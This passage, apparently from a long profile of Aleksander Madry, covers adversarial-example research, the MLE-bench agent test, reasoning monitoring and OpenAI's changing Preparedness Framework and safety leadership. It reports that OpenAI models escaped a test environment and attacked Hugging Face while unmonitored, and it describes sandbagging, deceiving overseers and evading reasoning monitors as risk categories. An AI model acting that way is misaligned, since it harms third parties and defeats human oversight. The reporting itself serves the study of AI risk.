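The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1 and moves in steps of 0.04, starting from the original image to keep things simple. To bring the score down, the attacker lowers the first and third pixels, which have positive weights, and raises the second:

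| | Pixels | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.20 | Cat |
| After step 1 | 0.56, 0.54, 0.16 | −0.04 | Not a cat |
| After step 2 | 0.52, 0.58, 0.12 | −0.28 | Not a cat |
| After step 3 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.10 | −0.40 | Not a cat |

The third step would have left each pixel 0.12 from its original value, so the projection reduces that distance to 0.1. More steps would change nothing. For a linear classifier, an attacker can lower the score by at most the limit multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6.

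A second classifier uses only the first pixel, with a weight of 1, and subtracts 0.45. Its score on the original image is 0.15, slightly worse than the first classifier's 0.2. But the attacker can lower that score by only 0.1, to 0.05, so the label stays "cat".

If a higher score means a lower loss, ordinary training on this image would favour the first classifier (0.2 against 0.15), while adversarial training would favour the second (0.05 against −0.40). The second classifier does slightly worse on the clean image but withstands the attack.

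The classifier in this example is linear, so its gradient is the same everywhere, and a single step of 0.1 would have found the worst case. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD takes many small steps and checks the direction each time.

### How well it worked

Madry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Their network labelled 95.2% of the test images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it did as follows:

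| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One large step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, worked out on a separately trained copy of the network | 64.2% |

The network still failed on more than half the images under the 20-step attack, and the researchers called its robustness "still far from satisfactory". They did much better on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. There, the one-step attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while the adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest PGD attack.

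Network size mattered a great deal. Small networks trained against PGD attacks learned nothing useful and put every image in the same class, although they could learn the task well without an attacker.

The paper's talk of "guaranteed" robustness was too strong. If the worst-case loss is small, no allowed change can fool the network, but PGD only finds a bad case and cannot prove that it is the worst. The researchers had good reason to trust PGD, because they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and the results were almost equally bad for the network every time. They concluded that attackers who rely on gradients probably could not do much better. This is strong evidence, but only about one kind of attacker. The researchers also published their code and invited others to break the networks.

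### How far robustness has come since

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 46% to about 75%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models in July 2026. The best one for CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones, with the same limit of 8 on changes to each colour value.

The two figures come from different attacks. Bunzel used results from AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that has become the standard test. *MeanSparse* (2024), which introduced the method behind the leading model, reports that the model is 78.21% accurate under 50 steps of PGD. This figure is more comparable to the 45.8% from 2017, and makes the progress look slightly larger.

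Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. The leading model trails the best ordinary model by 5.9 percentage points. Across the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same or similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points, nearly the same as the 7.9 points that Madry's team lost in 2017. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. There, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary one by an average of 21 points.

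Perfect accuracy under attack is probably impossible on this test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed people attacked images and estimated that they would get about 90% right. It also classified 727 of the 2,629 attacked images it examined as invalid, and forecast that models could also reach at most about 90%. If that ceiling is correct, the leading model has closed roughly two thirds of the gap between it and the 2017 result.

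### Why adversarial examples exist

Madry was the last of six authors on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples partly because they have learned something true about the data. Most researchers had treated adversarial examples as a defect in the models that better training might remove.

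A feature, in their sense, is anything a network can measure in an image, such as how furry it looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value multiplied by the label is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays at or above some positive level after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on this measure and an attacker can always lower it by 0.5. The feature is useful on ordinary images, but it isn't robust, because under attack it averages −0.2 and points to the wrong class.

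Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including faint patterns that people cannot see. An attacker can then fool the network by changing those patterns without visibly changing the image. This would also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, because both have learned the same patterns from similar data.

The main experiment tested whether these invisible patterns are useful. The researchers took an image of, for example, a dog, changed it slightly until an ordinary network labelled it a cat, and gave it the label "cat". They did this across the training set, so the images looked mislabelled to any person. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

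There were two versions. In one, the researchers chose each false label at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog became a cat. They repeated both with a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photos:

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
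| Random false labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| False labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is lower than the random one but more persuasive, because images that looked like dogs were always labeled "cat" in that version. A network that learned from visible shapes would therefore get normal dogs wrong. It could get them right only by learning the invisible dog patterns that the researchers had added to images of another animal.

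Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the training method.

### The objection that some are just bugs

Preetum Nakkiran, a researcher at Harvard and OpenAI, showed that the title claimed too much. Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) describes attacks that fool one network but not ten similar ones. These attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD attacks fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

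Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the new attacks, and the effect disappeared. The network got only 2.5% of normal images right. These adversarial examples contained no useful patterns to learn, so they must have exploited quirks of a single network.

A second test used images that were all black or all white, with a little noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and resist very large changes to the pixels. But a standard network, trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01, on a scale where black and white were 2 apart. Since the data had no fragile features, the training must have caused the weakness.

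In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to say adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They meant that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because networks would still learn fragile but useful features. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this narrower claim and support part of it, since the attacks from which a new network learned nothing were also the ones that failed to transfer to other networks.

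The size of the effect is less certain. When Nakkiran repeated the original experiment using ordinary PGD and a limit on the change to each pixel, the new network got 23.7% of normal images right but followed the false labelling rule on 40.4%, so it relied more on visible features than on invisible ones. With a limit on the total change to the image instead, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, which fits the original paper better.

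Gabriel Goh of OpenAI raised the concern that, in the random-label version, the attack may add faint traces of visible features to the images. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), he calculated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that this can happen and pointed to the fixed-rule version, which they had designed partly to rule it out.

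Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adapts the title and proposes a rival explanation based on superposition, the idea that networks pack more features into their neurons than they can keep fully separate.

A broader criticism was that tiny changes to pixels are a small part of what can go wrong with a model in use, and Engstrom and colleagues accepted this. When Madry ran the Preparedness team, he dealt with a much wider set of failures, but the framework's search for a model's worst behaviour follows the same logic as adversarial training, which is that average behaviour is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get from a model.

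### MLE-bench

In October 2024, three months after Madry left the safety post, OpenAI published *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), a test of whether AI agents can do the work of machine learning engineers. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing the errors. The paper lists Madry last of 12 authors, who include Tejal Patwardhan and Lilian Weng, both of whom had taken on parts of his old job.

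MLE-bench probably began as Preparedness work, so it is poor evidence of what Madry did in his new role. The researchers were already using Kaggle's list of competitions in May 2024, when he still ran the Preparedness team, and they proposed the test as a measure of model autonomy under the Preparedness Framework.

Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given set of data. Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished competitions, excluded those organised by the site's users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand, keeping 75. In one, competitors predict how quickly mRNA vaccines break down, and in another they help decipher ancient scrolls. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than two hours to produce a sensible solution for each of 22 competitions, and more than ten hours for each of 15, not counting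 model training.

Each agent had 24 hours per competition and a computer with one graphics processor. It received the competition's description and data, and had to submit a file of predictions. The researchers scored the file and compared it with the original human entrants' results. An agent earned a medal if its score would have won one, which in the largest competitions meant finishing in the top 10%.

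The agent had to train a separate model to make the predictions. It could not fill in answers from memory or look up other people's solutions. The researchers used software to check for rule-breaking and copied code.

The best combination was o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, with a scaffold called AIDE. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, and AIDE's makers built it for Kaggle competitions. Together they won a medal in 16.9% of competitions on average:

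| Model | Scaffold | Competitions with a medal |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 0.8% |

The 16.9% result included an average of seven gold medals, more than the five Kaggle requires for Grandmaster, its top rank. But the agents could use newer techniques than many of the original competitors had, and some of the competitions had never awarded medals.

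The score also depended on how many attempts and how much time the agents had. With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of them, twice as many as with one attempt. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its score from 8.7% to 11.8%. A second graphics processor made no clear difference, and the researchers found no sign in the records they read that GPT-4o had tried to use it. The agents often failed for reasons such as running out of memory or submitting an invalid file without using the tool that would have caught the error.

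The 16.9% result from 2024 is no guide to what agents can do today, because OpenAI has since gone from o1-preview to GPT-6.2. By October 2025, researchers "usually" used MLE-bench to measure this kind of ability, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025). Newer scores are hard to compare with the 2024 scores unless the scaffold, time limit and number of attempts are the same. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that one model's performance could differ dramatically between scaffolds.

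An agent could win medals in most of MLE-bench's 75 Kaggle competitions and still be poor at choosing research questions, because each competition comes with a fixed question and a clear measure of success. Choosing the question is much of the work in open-ended AI research, which the framework Madry worked with required for its high level for autonomy. *FML-bench* (2025) also criticises MLE-bench for emphasising tasks like managing data and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from a deeper understanding of machine learning.

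### Reasoning research and written reasoning as a safety check

Public descriptions of Madry's reasoning project from July 2024 give little detail. Neither Altman's post nor The Information's report named a model, a goal or the people he would work with. He may have contributed to o1, but OpenAI released it less than two months after the news of his move, so he would have had little time to shape it. He more likely worked on later models, though there is no public account of his part in any of them.

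His publications from these years deal more with safety than with reasoning. Besides MLE-bench, they include the study of GPT-4 and biological threats, which came out while he still ran Preparedness. In 2025, he co-wrote research on whether a model's written reasoning can serve as a safety check.

A person or another model reads the steps a reasoning model writes out, and may detect that it is about to do something it should not. This is useful only as long as the written steps reflect how the model reaches its answer. The work drew on both of Madry's jobs at OpenAI and fits the company's 2024 statement that he would still do core safety work after the move.

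By the end of 2026, this kind of check looked less dependable. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results from its pre-release tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute had warned in May that this was likely.

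The institute looked at monitoring in general, including monitors that see an agent's actions as well as its written reasoning, so its overall finding doesn't mean that reading a model's reasoning has stopped working. But developers cannot assume that this check will remain as useful as it was when Madry and his co-authors studied it. The institute considers oversight increasingly important because developers still cannot guarantee that their agents will behave as intended.

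## Who has run OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk since then?

After Madry lost the post, responsibility passed to two executives, then to one, and then to several teams. OpenAI later hired a new head from a rival, and then divided the work among separate leaders for each kind of danger. In August 2026 OpenAI said those leaders report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company still has a Preparedness team.

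| Period | Who ran the work | Who was above them | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng | Unclear | December 2023 framework |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | Candela | Unclear | December 2023 framework |
| March 2025 to early 2026 | Several teams, with the Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance | OpenAI's leadership | April 2025 framework |
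| Early 2026 to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Unclear | April 2025 framework, plus a legal companion from May 2026 |
| Since late July 2026 | A leader for each of three subjects | Saachi Jain, in a division run by Mia Glaese | April 2025 framework, which OpenAI said in August it was rewriting |

### Candela and Weng

Weng left OpenAI in November 2024, about four months after she and Candela took over, and Candela continued to run Preparedness. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded Weng as head of safety systems.

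Candela stopped running the team around late March 2025, after about eight months, slightly less time than Madry. OpenAI again made no announcement. The news came out in mid-April, when Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. He had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to build things again. An OpenAI spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the next version of the Preparedness Framework and would probably keep some connection with the work.

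OpenAI did not appoint a new head. The spokesperson said that the company had spread the work across several teams and put all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal, a five-year OpenAI employee, had led for about two months. Governance included deciding which safeguards a model needed.

It is less clear who managed the testing. In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* called Heidecke "Chief of Preparedness", but Stan lists him as head of safety systems from 2024 onwards. He may have held both titles, or The Decoder may have got it wrong. Stan's account of Heidecke's job includes the preparedness tests, so Heidecke was probably the most senior manager responsible for them. He also answered reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing, saying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

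### An older committee with a bigger job

The Safety Advisory Group was already part of OpenAI's December 2023 framework, and OpenAI told the Paris summit in February 2025 that it had set up the group. Some coverage of the April 2025 framework nevertheless gave the impression that the group was new.

The advisory group's role has changed since 2023, when it advised on the Preparedness team's monthly reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not mention a Preparedness team or a monthly report. Instead, the advisory group oversees the whole framework with the head of the safety organisation. It receives a Capabilities Report on each model the framework covers and, if the model needs protections, a Safeguards Report.

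Under the 2023 rules, the board's directors were to receive the relevant documents without asking. The 2025 rules instead give its Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and the power to demand reports. The board can still reverse a decision, but the committee may need to know which reports to ask for. OpenAI also removed the line about its leaders consulting the board when they appoint the group's members. Without automatic reports to the board, anyone doing Madry's old job would have had less influence.

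Ordinary employees can now request a summary of a model's test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. They can also report suspected breaches of the framework.

OpenAI did not publish the names of the group's members. They serve one-year terms, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair is also supposed to rotate, so Agarwal's position would have come up for review in early 2026.

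### What the April 2025 framework covers

OpenAI published the new framework on 15 April 2025. The changes were its first since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It now tracks three categories of danger instead of four:

| Category in 2023 | What happened to it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Kept |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical kept; nuclear and radiological moved to research |
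| Persuasion | Dropped |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement kept; long-range autonomy and self-copying moved to research |

"Research" means that OpenAI studies a danger but has set no thresholds for it. OpenAI has also added sandbagging and undermining safeguards to the research list. A model sandbags when it performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. It can undermine safeguards by, for example, deceiving the people or software overseeing it.

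To be tracked, a danger must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can describe how AI would lead to the harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests can show how close a model is to making it possible.
- **Severe:** It could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** People could not already do it with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
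- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** The harm is immediate, or nobody could realistically undo it.

OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit the framework. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI planned to handle it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, treated this decision as the main news. The dispute over GPT-4o's tests also concerned the persuasion category.

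There is a reasonable case for the decision, because propaganda usually works slowly and through many channels. Testing a model before release may show little about the damage propaganda will do, while monitoring might catch a real campaign. But a danger that is slow and hard to measure can still be large. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected more broadly that the framework applies only to "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong".

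The criteria depend heavily on measurement, as the example of nuclear weapons shows. OpenAI thinks nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones, but it can't study them fully without classified information. It also pointed to physical obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

The change in how OpenAI treats self-copying is harder to defend. In 2023, OpenAI counted a model's ability to copy itself as critical, so finding it could halt the model's development. Under the 2025 framework, if OpenAI finds this ability, the listed response is to make it a tracked category, so OpenAI would have to start writing the rules when it already needed them.

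### What High and Critical now require

OpenAI also cut the four levels to two, High and Critical, explaining that low and medium had played no part in carrying out the work. Little is lost, because the old rules allowed release only at medium or below, so the important line was between medium and high.

In simplified form, the thresholds are now:

| Category | High | What High requires | Critical |
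|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release | Let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish with the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model itself misbehaving before large-scale use inside OpenAI | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and run a new kind of attack from a goal alone |
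| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Strong security | Do AI research entirely alone |

For each of the three categories, the rule at the Critical level is that OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. It had not specified any in April 2025, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

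OpenAI loosened its threshold for biological threats and tightened one for cybersecurity. In 2023, a model that could help anyone at all create a known biological threat was rated Critical. OpenAI has since dropped that test, so the same model would now be rated High, and OpenAI could release it with enough safeguards. One cybersecurity test for Critical used to require that a model could exploit flaws in all software. It now requires this only for "many" well-defended critical systems.

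OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached Critical in self-improvement. The early sign is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The late sign is a generational improvement in models, as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations of models before it could confirm the late sign, so the rule to halt depends heavily on spotting the early sign.

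### How OpenAI judges safeguards

Madry's team was supposed to run the same tests on a model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI now calls that approach "flawed" and instead lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, matches safeguards to each, and tests how well each safeguard works.

A model that reaches High in biology could, for example, cause harm by answering a dangerous question from someone with a little training, so OpenAI trains it to refuse and pays experts to try to get round the refusals. Some attempts will succeed, so OpenAI also monitors use and measures how quickly it catches the people responsible. It could also limit the riskiest abilities to customers whose identity it has checked, then test whether someone it has banned can open a new account.

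This is more informative than a second score. A model that refuses every question in a test may look safe, but the result is weak evidence of how long a determined person would need to get an answer.

The new method also leaves more to judgement. The old limit for release was a set level, though vaguely defined. Now the advisory group must be satisfied that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework gives examples of tests but no pass marks. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman focused on how sure OpenAI has to be, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, particularly in cybersecurity, the only category in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against a misbehaving model.

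OpenAI also loosened the timetable for testing. The 2023 rule required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, including during training. The 2025 rule requires automated tests before release, with slower expert studies when the advisory group wants them. OpenAI may also test a model partway through development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

The company's explanation is that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without a large new training run. That is a good reason not to rely on computing power alone, but OpenAI could still have kept the doubling rule as a minimum. Independent audits also became less certain, since OpenAI now promises outside testing only when it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. It gave safety drills lower priority than continuous attempts to break its own safeguards.

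### If a rival releases a dangerous model

The most controversial addition lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also:

- judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce publicly that it is making the change;
- keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to back this up.

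The argument for the clause is that a safeguard does little good if people can easily get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can already get instructions for making a known biological weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI's refusals mainly inconvenience scientists with legitimate questions.

The argument against it is that each company could use another's recklessness as an excuse. OpenAI included the third condition to prevent "a race to the bottom", but a company needs only minimal safeguards to stay ahead of a rival with none. The condition on overall risk is much stronger, though OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. A second dangerous model can add risk even when one is already available, because it might be easier to use, more reliable or familiar to many more people.

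Rivals' models can also affect decisions without the clause, because the advisory group considers the existing risk from those models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a public announcement for that. But rivals cannot change whether an OpenAI model reaches High in biology, because OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

### Adler's criticism

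Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was glad overall that the company had updated the framework but accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He cited a 2023 promise to test versions of each model that had been given extra training for a particular kind of misuse. Under the new framework, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, and decides how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities based on the access it expects attackers to have. The framework's example of when to use extra training is a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release.

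Adler had a point in saying "quietly", because the framework's list of changes describes this part as giving "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities and does not mention that OpenAI had narrowed a promise.

OpenAI's best answer, also in the framework, is that tests should reflect what an attacker could do. Someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot retrain it. If OpenAI later lets customers retrain a model, that counts as a change in how it offers the model and may require new reports. OpenAI was asked that week about claims that it had cut its testing. It pointed to the new framework and said its safety practices "continue to be really rigorous".

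This answer works as long as nobody steals the model, because a thief with the weights could give it as much extra training as they wanted. OpenAI requires strong security for High models partly to prevent theft, but it uses the tests to decide which models are High. If the tests underestimate what a retrained model could do, OpenAI might protect the model too weakly, a problem the 2023 promise dealt with directly.

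### Hiring a new head from Anthropic

On 27 December 2025, about nine months after Candela moved on, Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness. The job paid $555,000 a year plus equity, according to *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). Altman warned that it would be "a stressful job".

The work he described covered all three tracked categories. The new head would help people defend computer systems without helping attackers, work out how to release biological abilities safely, and give the company confidence in running systems that can improve themselves. That month OpenAI had warned that some upcoming models could reach the High level in cybersecurity.

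Rogelberg called Madry the previous head of preparedness, which leaves out Candela, who describes himself on LinkedIn as a former head. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI had not announced that the job had become vacant or that it planned to fill it.

The advertisement suggests that OpenAI was no longer satisfied with having several teams and a committee in charge. It may have wanted someone to coordinate the work as the models became more dangerous. It may also have wanted someone to represent the work publicly while the company faced lawsuits over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users.

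In early 2026 OpenAI gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Altman said that OpenAI would soon be working with "extremely powerful models" and that Scandinaro had "his work cut out for him", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*.

Scandinaro almost certainly still held the post when Madry announced his departure on 21 May. A week later, OpenAI published a document that lists the head of preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it, separately from the head of safety systems.

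### A second framework for regulators

That document was OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said remains the "foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

The new document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new document counts a risk as serious if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

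It also brings back some risks that OpenAI had dropped. One of its four categories is harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI has set no levels for this category and still prefers to watch for misuse after release rather than test for it beforehand. Nuclear and radiological threats are also back on the list, with the same explanation of why OpenAI cannot fully test for them.

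Loss of control is the fourth category, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Its middle level includes models that can reliably evade monitoring of their written reasoning, the kind of check Madry studied in 2025. OpenAI calls most of this category's levels exploratory.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Heidecke's departure became public on 10 July 2026, when Wired reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams. In a memo to staff, chief research officer Mark Chen said the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, a new position. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

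Also in July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do, so it was not monitoring them at the time.

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. The company had described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Other outlets repeated the story on 17 August, for example in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

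OpenAI denied it the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, adding that the company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to "Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Constantin put the denial at the top of the article, acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

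The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest:

| Point | Financial Times | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the work continuing? | Yes | Yes |
| Who does it? | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject | Research leaders, divided by subject |
| Does the Preparedness team still exist? | No | Yes |

They may be using "team" differently. If it means a group with its own head, OpenAI's statement offers little evidence that one still exists, because it names no head of preparedness and does not explain how the three leaders work together. If it means everyone who does preparedness work under one executive, OpenAI is right, because all three leaders report to Jain. Their subjects also match the framework's three tracked categories exactly.

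The statement does not mention Scandinaro. He may lead work on one of the three subjects, have another role at OpenAI or have left. Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost their job.

OpenAI also changed how it described Jain's position. In July, the company called it interim and limited to safety systems. By 18 August, its spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

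### The first Critical model

These changes came just as OpenAI had to apply the framework to its hardest case yet. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cybersecurity abilities in its unreleased model Astra, and that it was slowing work on the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, making it the company's first model to receive that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This closely matches the definition of Critical that OpenAI adopted in 2025. The case for the rating would have been weaker under the 2023 definition, which required the same ability across all software.

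According to a summary of the announcement on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High in cybersecurity. OpenAI also rates its GPT-6.2 models as High in biology and chemistry. A High rating can be precautionary. OpenAI wrote in May that it had treated some models as crossing a threshold, without direct evidence that they had, because it could not rule it out.

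On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the existing version no longer suited the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The new version had evidently not appeared by 1 September, when the announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI therefore reached Critical before updating the framework, although it had expected to update the framework first.

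OpenAI did slow down, pausing about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and putting its largest training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that checks a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol, and has used it since 7 August whenever Astra works with tools.

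The episode is limited evidence that OpenAI can identify a dangerous model without a traditional Preparedness team. The first warning came only about a week after the reported break-up, so most of the testing behind it probably took place while Scandinaro was still in charge.

### One team or several?

Under the arrangement OpenAI described in August, the three research leaders report to Jain, whose safety teams report to Glaese. The Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards, and the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The safety organisation has continued to lose people, including David Robinson, who led its transparency work. Constantin (2026) reported his resignation in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

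There are good reasons to spread the work out. Testing whether a model can help make a virus takes very different skills from testing whether it can break into a bank. Madry's framework kept its categories separate partly so that specialists could design the tests for each. Safeguards also depend on people outside any preparedness team, such as those who train models to refuse requests, watch for misuse and protect the weights. A separate team can find a danger that it has no power to fix. Relying on one leader is also risky when leaders leave as often as they have at OpenAI.

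One argument for a central team is that some dangers cross subjects. In an example from OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can also work for long periods without direction might get round the company's monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track any other risk, including biological ones. The cybersecurity leader might see this as a hacking problem, and the biology leader might not see a problem at all. Constantin made a similar point about the reorganisation, writing that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

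Another difficulty is spotting new dangers. In 2023, the Preparedness team had to look for risks that were not yet on its list. Leaders responsible for three named subjects have less reason to look for risks outside them, and the framework's five criteria already favour dangers that OpenAI knows how to measure.

Accountability is also easier with one team. In 2025, a former employee complained that OpenAI's safety procedures were so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

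Jain or the advisory group can in principle provide the overall view, but the group mostly judges reports that other people prepare, and Jain also has to manage the rest of OpenAI's safety work. Specialist teams could do the testing well if one senior person had time to compare their results, look for what they missed and report directly to the board. Madry's job in 2023 combined those tasks, and OpenAI could restore the monthly report to the board without putting all the specialists back in one team.

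## How does his exit compare with those of other OpenAI safety staff?

Madry's exit was quieter than most of the well-known departures from OpenAI's safety work. Most of the others criticised the company publicly, some as they left and others months later. Madry is not known to have done so, and he had been out of his safety job for almost two years when he resigned.

### The main exits

| Who and when | Role | Stated reason | Criticised OpenAI? | Went to |
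|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher | He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time of AGI | Yes | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he founded |
| Ilya Sutskever, May 2024 | Chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | To work on a project that mattered to him personally | No | Safe Superintelligence, a company he co-founded |
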